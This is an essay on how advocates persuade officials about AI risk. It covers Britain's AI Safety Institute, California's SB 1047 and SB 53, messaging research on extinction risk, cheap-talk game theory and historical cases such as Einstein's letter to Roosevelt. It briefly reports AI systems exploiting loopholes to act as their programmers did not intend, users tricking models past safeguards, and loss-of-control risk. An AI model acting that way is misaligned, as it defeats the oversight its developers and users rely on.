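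Leaving the European Union had made the British government want a separate role. Ritchie and colleagues quote a minister who in 2021 saw Brexit as "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". A House of Lords committee had suggested a global summit in London as early as 2018. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed directly.

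The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains the timing of Sunak's actions better than the ambition does. The ambition was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, so it can't explain why he acted when he did. But it may explain his choice of a summit and a research institute, which would give Britain a leading position without new burdens on business.

### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

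The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration refers to such harm, and both the United States and China signed it. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, called the progress limited but meaningful.

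On the second day Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The institute would test models before and after release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", and presents Britain as the future "home of AI safety".

The institute depended on AI companies for access to the models it tested. In May the three company heads had promised early access, but nobody had settled what access meant. TIME reports that officials then asked for the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. Instead the testers used the companies' own servers, and the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. By January 2025 the institute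 had tested 16 models, including at least three leading models before their launch. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said the science was not strong enough to rule out every danger.

Sunak therefore changed policy as well as taking a public stance, but he did not propose binding rules for developers. His party had always favoured light regulation. The simplest reading is that he came to take a new danger seriously while keeping his older beliefs about government and business, as we would expect from Sabatier and Weible's tiers of belief. He was probably not motivated by votes, since Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, published by the Institute for Government, describes the summit as a success that voters were unlikely to notice.

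Government documents show whom Sunak met, what he said in public and what he set up. If TIME's sources remember correctly, he raised the risks himself. No document records who or what first persuaded him, so any claim that it was Hogarth, Clifford, the company heads or a think tank is inferred from the order of events.

### After Sunak left office

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024. Within a year, the summit series he had started as the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit in Paris. Jess Whittlestone, in her Transformer article, calls this a radical change of focus.

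The institute survived with a narrower remit. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted that it had focused on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) points out that Sunak had also given it social harms to study and that it had invited grant applications on them. The institute kept loss of control, the part of its original remit that matters most to advocates concerned with extinction.

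Some of the people stayed too, though not always in the same role. Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser under Labour. The Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* says his job was to carry out a 50-point plan to build up the British AI industry and spread the use of AI. In August 2025 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser, a role with the kind of access that advocates want with a new prime minister. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says she would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute.

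Labour had promised the binding regulation that Sunak avoided, but its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, named no AI bill. It said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, according to The Independent's *Labour announces host of new tech rules*. More than a year later, they had not even published a consultation. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* notes that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary during that period, had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He already knew about the danger, so ignorance of it does not explain the delay.

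The lack of a law left the institute vulnerable to losing access to new models. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he also promised to amend the cyber security bill to deal with loss-of-control risks. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social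 effects of AI, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

But the institute also gave later prime ministers a source of technical advice inside government, which Sunak had lacked in early 2023. Before Andy Burnham's warning to MPs on 30 November 2026, the institute sent him a letter saying that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The letter also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

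Burnham then announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, but no bill on developing frontier AI. The part of Sunak's AI work that he had given staff and a budget thus continued after he left office. An advocate whose best contact may soon lose an election has reason to ask for something that will keep working under a successor.

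### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom had to decide on a specific bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, wrote to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Decoder adds that outside auditors would have checked the safety protocols. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes a requirement that, before training a model, developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

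The bill's co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, and the California State Senate published statements from both after the veto. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it might drive businesses out of California, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi urged Newsom not to sign it. Fortune (2024) reports that Wiener called the bill "light-touch" and said it matched safety commitments the companies had already made voluntarily. He also said it was a chance for California to lead American technology policy, as it had on data privacy.

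Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave four main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them.
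- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.
- Rules for a young technology had to be able to keep pace with it.

Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, and began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that it might have to act without Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticised the message line by line in his newsletter, thezvi, replied that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

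Nobody outside Newsom's office can say how much the lobbying mattered. The message contains arguments similar to the industry's, but he could have held those views before anyone lobbied him.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should approach the most advanced AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, led the group, which reported in June 2025. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says the group recommended transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. The group also found that AI systems had exploited loopholes to behave in ways their programmers did not intend, and that competition between companies was undermining safety.

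Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The main terms below come from the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Tjan's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* (2025) describes which developers SB 53 covers, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the earlier bill's thresholds.

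| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 calculations to train; also some modified versions | Trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Safety plan | Publish it and submit it to the attorney general | Large developers publish it and explain how they apply recognised standards |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
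| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Liability | Attorney general could act over harm or imminent threats | Civil penalties for failing to comply with the law |
| Serious incidents | Developers report to the attorney general | Developers and the public can report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Department of Technology recommends updates every year |
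| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 addressed two of Newsom's four objections well. The expert report supplied the evidence he had asked for, and the annual updates would help the law keep pace with the technology. SB 53 did much less to address the other two, because it still singles out developers by computing power and its main duties apply to large companies regardless of where anyone uses their models.

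This suggests the veto message was not a complete list of Newsom's conditions. He may have found a crude threshold acceptable once the duties attached to it were lighter. An advocate who took the message literally might have written a bill covering small models and every high-risk use, which would have affected many more companies and probably drawn more opposition.

### Changing the ask

Tailoring can change the argument for a request or the request itself. Miller and AE Studio mainly changed the argument when they put AI risk in conservative terms, while Wiener and his allies changed the request. Wiener described his bill in both years as common sense and as an opportunity for California to lead. The bill changed much more than the case for it, so it is hard to credit Newsom's signature to a new framing.

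Newsom had conceded that the danger justified action, so a more vivid account of catastrophe would have argued for something he already accepted. He was closer to the version of Helen Marsh who agrees but cannot support the bill in front of her. Newsom had also chosen the expert group's leaders, so he could sign a bill based on their work without appearing to give in to the people whose bill he had rejected.

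The new request also changed who supported the bill. Anthropic had backed SB 1047 cautiously but was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, and Meta called the law a positive step. Encode AI, a youth-led organisation, helped to organise a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups that wrote to Newsom in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups still objected. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names spent millions on a late campaign against the bill, so signing it still had a political downside for Newsom.

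Newsom's decision is better documented than Sunak's. The public record includes his objections, the advice he requested, two bills to compare and Wiener's statement that the administration worked "with us to refine the legislation". Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, describes a tumultuous year of negotiations, but the record doesn't show what the two sides said in them. It also doesn't show how much the report, the weaker terms and the industry's partial support each mattered. There is little sign that Newsom's belief about the danger changed, and it didn't need to change for him to sign SB 53.

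### What the concessions gave up

A critic could reply that supporters won the signature by removing the most important provisions. Someone worried about loss of control would rather require developers to be able to shut a model down than to publish a plan. Liability would also have given developers a financial reason to prevent harm, whereas a company can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a weak plan and following it. KQED's headline, which refers to the tech industry's tastes, hints at the same complaint.

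Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on each bill's chance of becoming law and how much protection it would provide. If the stronger bill had a 10% chance and the weaker one a 60% chance, the weaker bill would be the better choice if it provided more than a sixth of the stronger bill's protection. Nobody knows the real numbers, but after the veto, SB 1047 clearly had a low chance of getting past the same governor.

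The calculation leaves out how a law affects later legislation. A weak law can satisfy the demand for action and make a stronger one harder to pass, but it can also produce incident reports and whistleblowers that strengthen the case for more regulation. SB 53's yearly review at least gives supporters a chance to ask for amendments. Passing SB 53 also did not end interest in a shutdown duty, which members of Congress proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Even that duty would help only if a developer noticed a problem in time.

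Newsom continued to sign narrower measures. In August 2026 his office announced that he had signed AB 1651, Republican assembly member Diane Dixon's bill about AI and the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers. His term ends in January 2027. SB 53 will remain in force under his successor unless the legislature repeals it or Congress overrides it. Britain's institute still needs the companies' consent to test their models.

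## Whether to name extinction risk, and whether every official should hear the same argument

Newsom had already accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe. Many officials have not, and advocates disagree about whether to mention human extinction to them.

About ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, not even cyberattacks, even though most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits on AI. They invited CeSIA to sign the submission. Ségerie, who recounts the episode, hesitated for two weeks and pressed them to name the risks. CeSIA eventually declined and sent its own submission, which named them.

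The organisations meant the letter to start a conversation, and they worried that a senior official who disagreed about one named risk would dismiss it without reading the rest. Ségerie calls this a defensible bet about a particular audience. But he sees it as part of a pattern in which groups that privately take catastrophic risk seriously repeatedly wrote about "unacceptable risks" without naming the one that mattered most to them. If the people closest to the problem censor themselves, he argues, officials will never hear of it. He admits to having done the same when CeSIA took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

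CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. About 7% raised something like loss of control, but Ségerie found only around ten that discussed extinction, uncontrollable superintelligence or humanity losing its power to AI. He attributes the low number to self-censorship. Some organisations must also have left extinction out because they have never considered it or don't believe in it, and a search for exact phrases would miss submissions that used different words.

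### The case for starting with nearer harms

People who would leave extinction out of a first conversation often take it seriously themselves. Their argument runs:

1. An official who hears about extinction at the start tends to dismiss the message, and perhaps the messenger.
2. The same official already cares about some nearer harm from AI, such as lost jobs or danger to children.
3. Attention won through the nearer harm can later extend to extinction, or can produce rules that reduce both dangers.
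4. The advocate should therefore begin with the nearer harm.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) gives three psychological reasons why people dismiss talk of extinction. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid the message or cling to what they already believed. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a forecast of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films have encouraged people to see it as a story about heroes and killer robots.

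These reasons come from research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, and Trippenbach and colleagues infer that they apply to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This defends their point about personal experience well, but it is a weaker defence of their point about death, since the film showed a great deal of death.

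Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which again suggests that people can tolerate talk of mass death if they recognise the danger.

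The method ranks messages only against one another, so a message can come last of six and still persuade people who would otherwise have heard nothing. The test also did not record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a representative. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by placing existential risk last in every demographic group, when the detailed findings place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The winning theme has a weakness too, because focus group participants who worried about their jobs rarely saw politics as the remedy, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

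The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries that June for its report *On the Razor's Edge*. AI ranked low when respondents listed important problems, but 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The survey doesn't show how people react to a message about extinction. Ségerie takes it as a hint that "issue bundling", where people come to AI risk through something they already care about, may work best. He says he knows of almost no other systematic work on the question.

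Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Extinction also came last in the American test, but job losses came first there, so the order of the nearer-term harms seems to depend on the country or the method.

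All of this research concerns the public. Unlike the respondents, an official can ask questions and has to consider how a position will look to colleagues. In 2026 a technology founder used these studies to argue against opening with extinction, but did no testing and limited the argument to campaigns that aim to mobilise voters. The founder praised ControlAI for raising extinction with politicians. The 125 politicians who signed ControlAI's statement may not be typical, but their signatures show that the dismissal predicted in the first premise is far from universal.

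The claim that concern about a nearer harm leads officials to worry about extinction has the least evidence. Ségerie found that Anthropic's Mythos model got ministerial advisers interested in cybersecurity, but their interest went no further. The Engagious script moved from present harms to catastrophes, but the firm did not report testing the reverse order. An advocate may not need to choose between immediate harms and extinction. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

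### The case for naming it

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that an advocate can get a rule adopted and still be worse off. Suppose officials act because they fear that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, or that users can trick models into ignoring their safeguards. AI companies then spend billions solving both problems and keep building more capable systems. The officials have what they wanted, and the advocate has to go back and explain that the main danger remains.

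The second conversation would be harder than the first. The officials would have to accept a danger that sounds stranger, from someone who had known about it all along and kept quiet. They would also have to win over everyone who had supported the rules for the original reason, while companies that had already complied objected that the government was changing its requirements. Ségerie similarly argues that when officials adopt a measure without understanding its purpose, nobody in the government can explain why it should stay once it becomes inconvenient.

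Neither of them gives an example of an AI rule that failed this way. Laws also sometimes expand beyond their original purpose. The technology founder points to Britain's Online Safety Act, which drew much of its support from concern about children and now covers some AI chatbots. But chatbots can harm children in ways similar to those Parliament had in mind. A law against biological weapons would have to be extended much further to stop a company from building superintelligence.

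A reader of the post defended imperfect rules with a calculation based on invented numbers. The reader assumed an 80% chance that AI will become dangerous slowly. Ordinary regulation has a 50% chance of working in that case and no chance if the danger arrives suddenly, while a more drastic strategy has a 5% chance either way. Ordinary regulation then has a 40% chance of working overall, and it remains the better choice unless the chance of a slow change is below 10%. Part of this dispute about persuasion is therefore a disagreement about how quickly AI will become dangerous.

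Warning officials about nearer harms can also backfire. An official who hears that AI could hack almost anything may decide that his country needs such a system first.

Advocates who hide their motives also risk being exposed. The post suggests imagining that officials read a newspaper article describing the advocates as people who infiltrate politics because they fear the Terminator, and it considers a plan bad if it would then stop working. The article about effective altruists that David Sacks shared with American conservatives came close to this. Another reader thought the worry about dishonesty was unrealistic, because people in politics constantly say things for tactical reasons. That may be so, but an official who expects tactical statements will discount honest warnings too.

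García Martínez of ControlAI has a rule for avoiding this: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She argues that if advocates change their message to please one party, the inconsistency will become obvious and they will lose the trust of the people they hoped to persuade. Members of a parliament talk to one another, so an argument made to one can reach the others. She can still choose examples to suit the listener. Her question about whether company boards always prevent harm suited one sceptical parliamentarian, but he could have repeated it to anybody.

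The two sides are closer than they first appear. After talking to people who work in policy, the post's author conceded that raising other risks may be a fine way to get a meeting, provided the advocate then talks about existential risk as well. According to a later note, the post no longer fully represents the author's views. Ségerie accepts that an advocate need not be as blunt as possible in a first meeting, particularly if the recommendation makes sense without any belief in catastrophe. Their main disagreement with the joint submission's approach is about how long to wait before mentioning extinction. In a conversation, an advocate can raise it ten minutes later or at the next meeting, but a written submission may be read only once.

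### Why an official may learn little from a frank warning

Both sides of this dispute assume that an official who hears a warning will learn something from it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why this assumption can fail even when everyone reasons correctly. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't gives the receiver a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

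Let m be the true level of danger from AI, between 0 and 1. The advocate knows m, but the official does not and considers every value equally likely. The official chooses how strict a policy to adopt, y, and wants it to match the danger, so his loss is (y − m)². The advocate also wants stricter rules when the danger is greater, but she always wants y to be 0.1 above m, so her loss is (y − m − 0.1)².

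The advocate cannot credibly give this official an exact number, because however he interprets her words, she will choose the ones that make him believe the danger is 0.1 higher than it is. If he believed whatever number he heard, she would say 0.6 when she knew the danger was 0.5. If he learned to subtract 0.1, she would say 0.7.

A vaguer report can work. Suppose she says only whether the danger is below 0.3 or above it:

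- If he hears "below 0.3", his best choice is the midpoint of 0 and 0.3, which is 0.15.
- If he hears "above 0.3", his best choice is the midpoint of 0.3 and 1, which is 0.65.
- If the danger is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4. Both of his choices are 0.25 away from that, so she doesn't mind which message she sends.
- If the danger is 0.2, she wants 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "below".
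- If the danger is 0.5, she wants 0.6 and truthfully says "above".

Splitting the scale at 0.5 would fail because the advocate would sometimes gain by lying. The official would choose 0.25 if told "below 0.5" and 0.75 if told "above 0.5". An advocate who knew the danger was 0.45 would want the official to choose 0.55, and falsely saying "above 0.5" would get her closer to that.

The same reasoning gives the dividing point for any bias b. If the dividing point is c, the official chooses c/2 or (1 + c)/2. The advocate is indifferent at c when her preferred policy, c + b, lies halfway between those choices, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b. A bias of 0.1 puts the dividing point at 0.3. A bias of 0.25 puts it at 0, so "below" no longer covers any range and the official learns nothing from any message. Finer distinctions require a smaller bias, and Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives a condition under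 which three credible messages need a bias of less than 1/12, or about 0.083. He gives the bias to the receiver, which reverses the scale but leaves the limits unchanged.

The official may also ignore every message, whatever the level of bias. The advocate then has no reason to choose her words carefully, so he is right to ignore them. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected parts of the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, but the general result still holds.

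Distrust hurts the advocate as well. Compared with giving no information, the two-part message reduces the official's average loss from about 0.083 to about 0.031, and hers from 0.093 to 0.041. If he could rely on her to report the exact truth, her loss would fall to 0.01, even though he would always choose a slightly less strict policy than she wanted. An advocate therefore gains from a reputation for accuracy, even when accuracy means admitting that some danger is small.

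In the example, "above 0.3" covers dangers of both 0.35 and 0.95, and stronger wording can't reliably separate them. An official who thinks an advocate would favour a ban on almost any evidence may take "extinction" to mean only that the danger isn't trivial, even if he doesn't fear death and reasons well about exponential growth. The model may also explain why a retired general might do better than a campaigner with a security-minded legislator. If the general is known to want roughly the same policies as the legislator, his warning can convey more.

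Officials also learn more from evidence they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. García Martínez's list of scientists who signed a warning about extinction is closer to disclosure, because anyone can look it up. So is a published experiment on an AI model, although a forecast drawn from it is still hard to verify. An official who knows that evidence exists can ask for it and become suspicious if the advocate refuses, but someone reading the joint submission might not have known there was anything to ask for.

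The figure of 0.3 comes from a simplified model and is not a prediction about ministers. Real advocates return to the same offices for years, so a false warning can damage them later. They also may not know the true danger any better than the official does. Many sincerely disagree with officials about the facts, whereas in the model the two sides can differ only in what they want.

### One speaker and two audiences

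*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models one informed speaker who addresses two listeners, either privately or together. There are two possible states of the world, and each listener has one action that suits each state. The speaker can be honest with a listener in private only if, in both states, the speaker does at least as well when that listener believes the truth as when she believes the opposite. In public, the same condition applies to the speaker's combined payoff from both listeners.

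Suppose an advocate knows whether a proposed AI law is light or demanding. A business-minded minister will support a light law, and safety campaigners will support a demanding one. The advocate wants support from both. The invented figures below show what the advocate gains when a listener believes the truth about the law instead of the opposite.

| The law is | Minister | Campaigners | Both together |
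|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Demanding | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In private, the advocate has a reason to tell the minister that a demanding law is light, and to tell the campaigners that a light law is demanding. Both listeners can work this out, so neither should believe a private assurance. When the advocate addresses them together, telling the truth is the better choice whether the law is light or demanding. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest that it might apply to a politician with liberal and conservative constituents. The effect depends on the sizes of the gains. If misleading the minister about a demanding law were worth 4 instead of 1, the total in that row would be −1, and the public statement would lose its credibility too.

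Public statements are not always better, because an honest conversation with one listener may become impossible when another can hear. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, they might only posture. Similarly, Helen Marsh, the invented legislator, might tell an advocate in private that AI frightens her but deny it when her party's leaders are listening.

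A speaker who has no reason to mislead either of two listeners in private has no reason to mislead them together, so an advocate who is honest in every meeting can also publish what she says there. ControlAI's British briefings were private, but officials who compare notes can notice inconsistencies, which puts some of the same pressure on an advocate as speaking in public. In a government where the relevant officials rarely talk to one another, García Martínez's rule would depend much more on the advocate's conscience.

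Farrell and Gibbons also explain why a speaker might prefer to be vague. A boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion, but wants both to stay, may choose to say nothing. Both will stay if each thinks her chances are good enough, whereas the truth would drive one away. The joint submission could have had a similar effect. An official worried about deepfakes and another worried about losing control of AI might both welcome a text about "unacceptable risks", because each could read the phrase as covering their own concern. The organisations gave a different reason for leaving the risk unnamed, but this is another advantage of doing so.

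The comparison changes again when speakers can prove their statements. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline then disappears, and that speakers can instead end up revealing everything in private but not in public. Advocates who bring documents to a meeting may thus have less need of a second audience to make them believable. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should conclude when someone chooses to say privately what he could have said in public, though many officials would probably want to know why he did.

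### Testing whether tailoring misleads

An advocate cannot give every reason for a policy in one meeting, so choosing among true reasons is not dishonest in itself. It becomes misleading when the official bases a decision on a false belief that the advocate created or knowingly left in place.

An advocate can check for this before a meeting. She should believe each reason she plans to give and think it supports her request. She should then imagine the official later reading her notes from every other meeting, including her main motive and what she plans to request next. If he would be surprised but decide the same way, she is only choosing which reasons to present. But she would mislead him if the notes would give him good grounds to change his decision, and in that case she needs to tell him the missing fact beforehand. She must also answer truthfully if he asks. A minister deciding whether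 to fund faster vaccine development, for example, probably doesn't need to hear about superintelligence. The answer is less obvious in three other cases.

**The joint submission.** The organisations presumably believed what they wrote. If they were asking governments to discuss which risks are unacceptable, an official who later discovered that they feared catastrophe would have little reason to withdraw from the discussion. She would have a reason if she had endorsed the text and the organisations then presented her endorsement as support for limits on superintelligence, because she would have agreed to something without knowing what it was. The submission is therefore acceptable as an invitation to talk but not as a commitment. Naming the risk, as CeSIA wanted, would have removed the problem but lost some readers.

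An advocate might ask a growth-minded minister to make AI companies report serious incidents, arguing that they would learn from one another's failures. She believes this, but she also hopes the reports will build support for a ban on superintelligence, which the minister would oppose. He might still want the law, but he has good reason to consider whether it would create pressure for a ban, and he might want to write it differently. She should tell him that her organisation favours a ban and that she thinks the law is worth having without one. She doesn't have to spend the meeting arguing for the ban.

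An advocate might tell a legislator who fears China that limits on chip exports will help the United States pull further ahead, and tell another, who wants arms control, that the limits will slow the race. Both claims could be true, since the limits might delay China and give American developers time to be careful. But the first legislator would reconsider if he learned that she hoped the United States would use its lead to slow down. If she is unsure what American companies would do with the extra time, she can tell both legislators so and still emphasize China to one and arms control to the other. If she expects the companies to speed up, she cannot honestly tell the second legislator that the limits will slow the race.

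## Three earlier attempts to persuade a particular leader

It is hard to tell what persuaded Rishi Sunak in 2023, because the only accounts of his meetings are recent and incomplete. Older attempts to persuade a single leader are easier to check, because archives hold letters from the time, historians have debated them, and several participants gave their own accounts. In 1939 an economist urged Franklin Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium. In 1944 a physicist asked Winston Churchill to think about who would control the atomic bomb, and in 2000 a rock singer asked Senator Jesse Helms to help cancel the debts of poor countries.

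### Alexander Sachs and Franklin Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, a group of physicists, several of them refugees from Hitler, feared that scientists in Germany would build a uranium bomb. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, needed a way to reach President Roosevelt. A friend suggested Alexander Sachs, an economist at the bank Lehman Brothers who had advised Roosevelt unofficially since 1933.

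According to *Einstein–Szilard letter*, Sachs had already spoken to the president about uranium, but the physicists Enrico Fermi and George Pegram had reported that a bomb was a remote prospect. Sachs offered to deliver a letter and suggested that somebody more prestigious than Szilard sign it. Albert Einstein was the obvious choice because he was world-famous and, according to the FDR Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011), already knew the Roosevelts. Einstein's name would impress the president, and Sachs could deliver the letter because he had access to the president's office.

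In the letter, dated 2 August, Einstein noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. His request was small by comparison. He wanted Roosevelt "to speed up the experimental work" (quoted in Bush, 2015, *October 11*).

Sachs did not get his appointment until 11 October. According to a book passage on the blog infoproc (2017), he could always get into the White House, yet he waited nearly ten weeks. The FDR Library attributes the delay to the outbreak of war. The University of Washington Information School says instead that Roosevelt's staff kept Sachs away because he talked too much. Szilard and his colleagues concluded that the president did not take the danger seriously, according to OSTI, a US Energy Department office that publishes a history of the bomb project. They may have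 misread his lack of time as a lack of concern. Roosevelt had no known objection to atomic research, and he was occupied with the same German threat that worried them.

The best-known part of the story comes from Sachs himself. *Alexander Sachs* reproduces a version in which he went back to Roosevelt on 12 October and told him about Robert Fulton, a young American inventor who offered Napoleon a fleet of steamships that could land an army in England in any weather. Napoleon thought ships without sails were impossible and sent Fulton away. Sachs said Napoleon might have changed the history of the nineteenth century if he had shown more imagination and humility. Roosevelt sent for a bottle of brandy from Napoleon's time, poured two glasses and said Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up".

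The Napoleon story suited Roosevelt, who had once been assistant secretary of the navy and could see the point without following any physics. But the University of Washington account puts his remark on 11 October, after Sachs had read the letter aloud, and mentions no second visit, so nobody can now say whether the story made any difference.

Roosevelt acted quickly. On 19 October, he replied to Einstein that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*). This became the Uranium Committee. Its first grant for experiments was $6,000, but progress was so slow that Einstein wrote again to speed it up.

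DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, a page for schools, repeats the common view that the letter launched the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014). He explains that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. It had not convinced the scientists who ran American war research that a bomb was worth trying to build.

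The British MAUD committee then found that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. It sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure they understood. His message reached Vannevar Bush, one of those scientific administrators, in late 1941. Bush and several physicists took the work away from the Uranium Committee and sped it up, and by late 1942 the United States had a real bomb programme.

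So Sachs probably got the physicists a committee and a little money sooner than they would have otherwise. Wellerstein thinks something like the committee might have appeared anyway, since others had told Roosevelt about fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, before the letter arrived. He also doubts that the committee was necessary for what followed. *What if Einstein had not sent the letter to Roosevelt?* (Santos, 2023) still calls the letter a crucial element in the process that led to the bomb. Wellerstein's case is stronger because after more than a year the committee had produced mostly reports. The decision to build a bomb came after new technical evidence had reached someone with the authority to reorganise the research.

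### Niels Bohr and Winston Churchill

The physicist Niels Bohr reached England in October 1943 after escaping from occupied Denmark. He then visited the American laboratories as part of the British team. Bohr expected the bomb to work and worried about what would happen afterwards. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the weapon. He hoped that early openness would make it possible to agree on international control and avoid an arms race.

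He had a good sponsor in Sir John Anderson, the cabinet minister responsible for the British project. He also believed he had encouragement from Washington. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, had told him that the president was worried about the bomb and hoped to work out with Churchill what to do.

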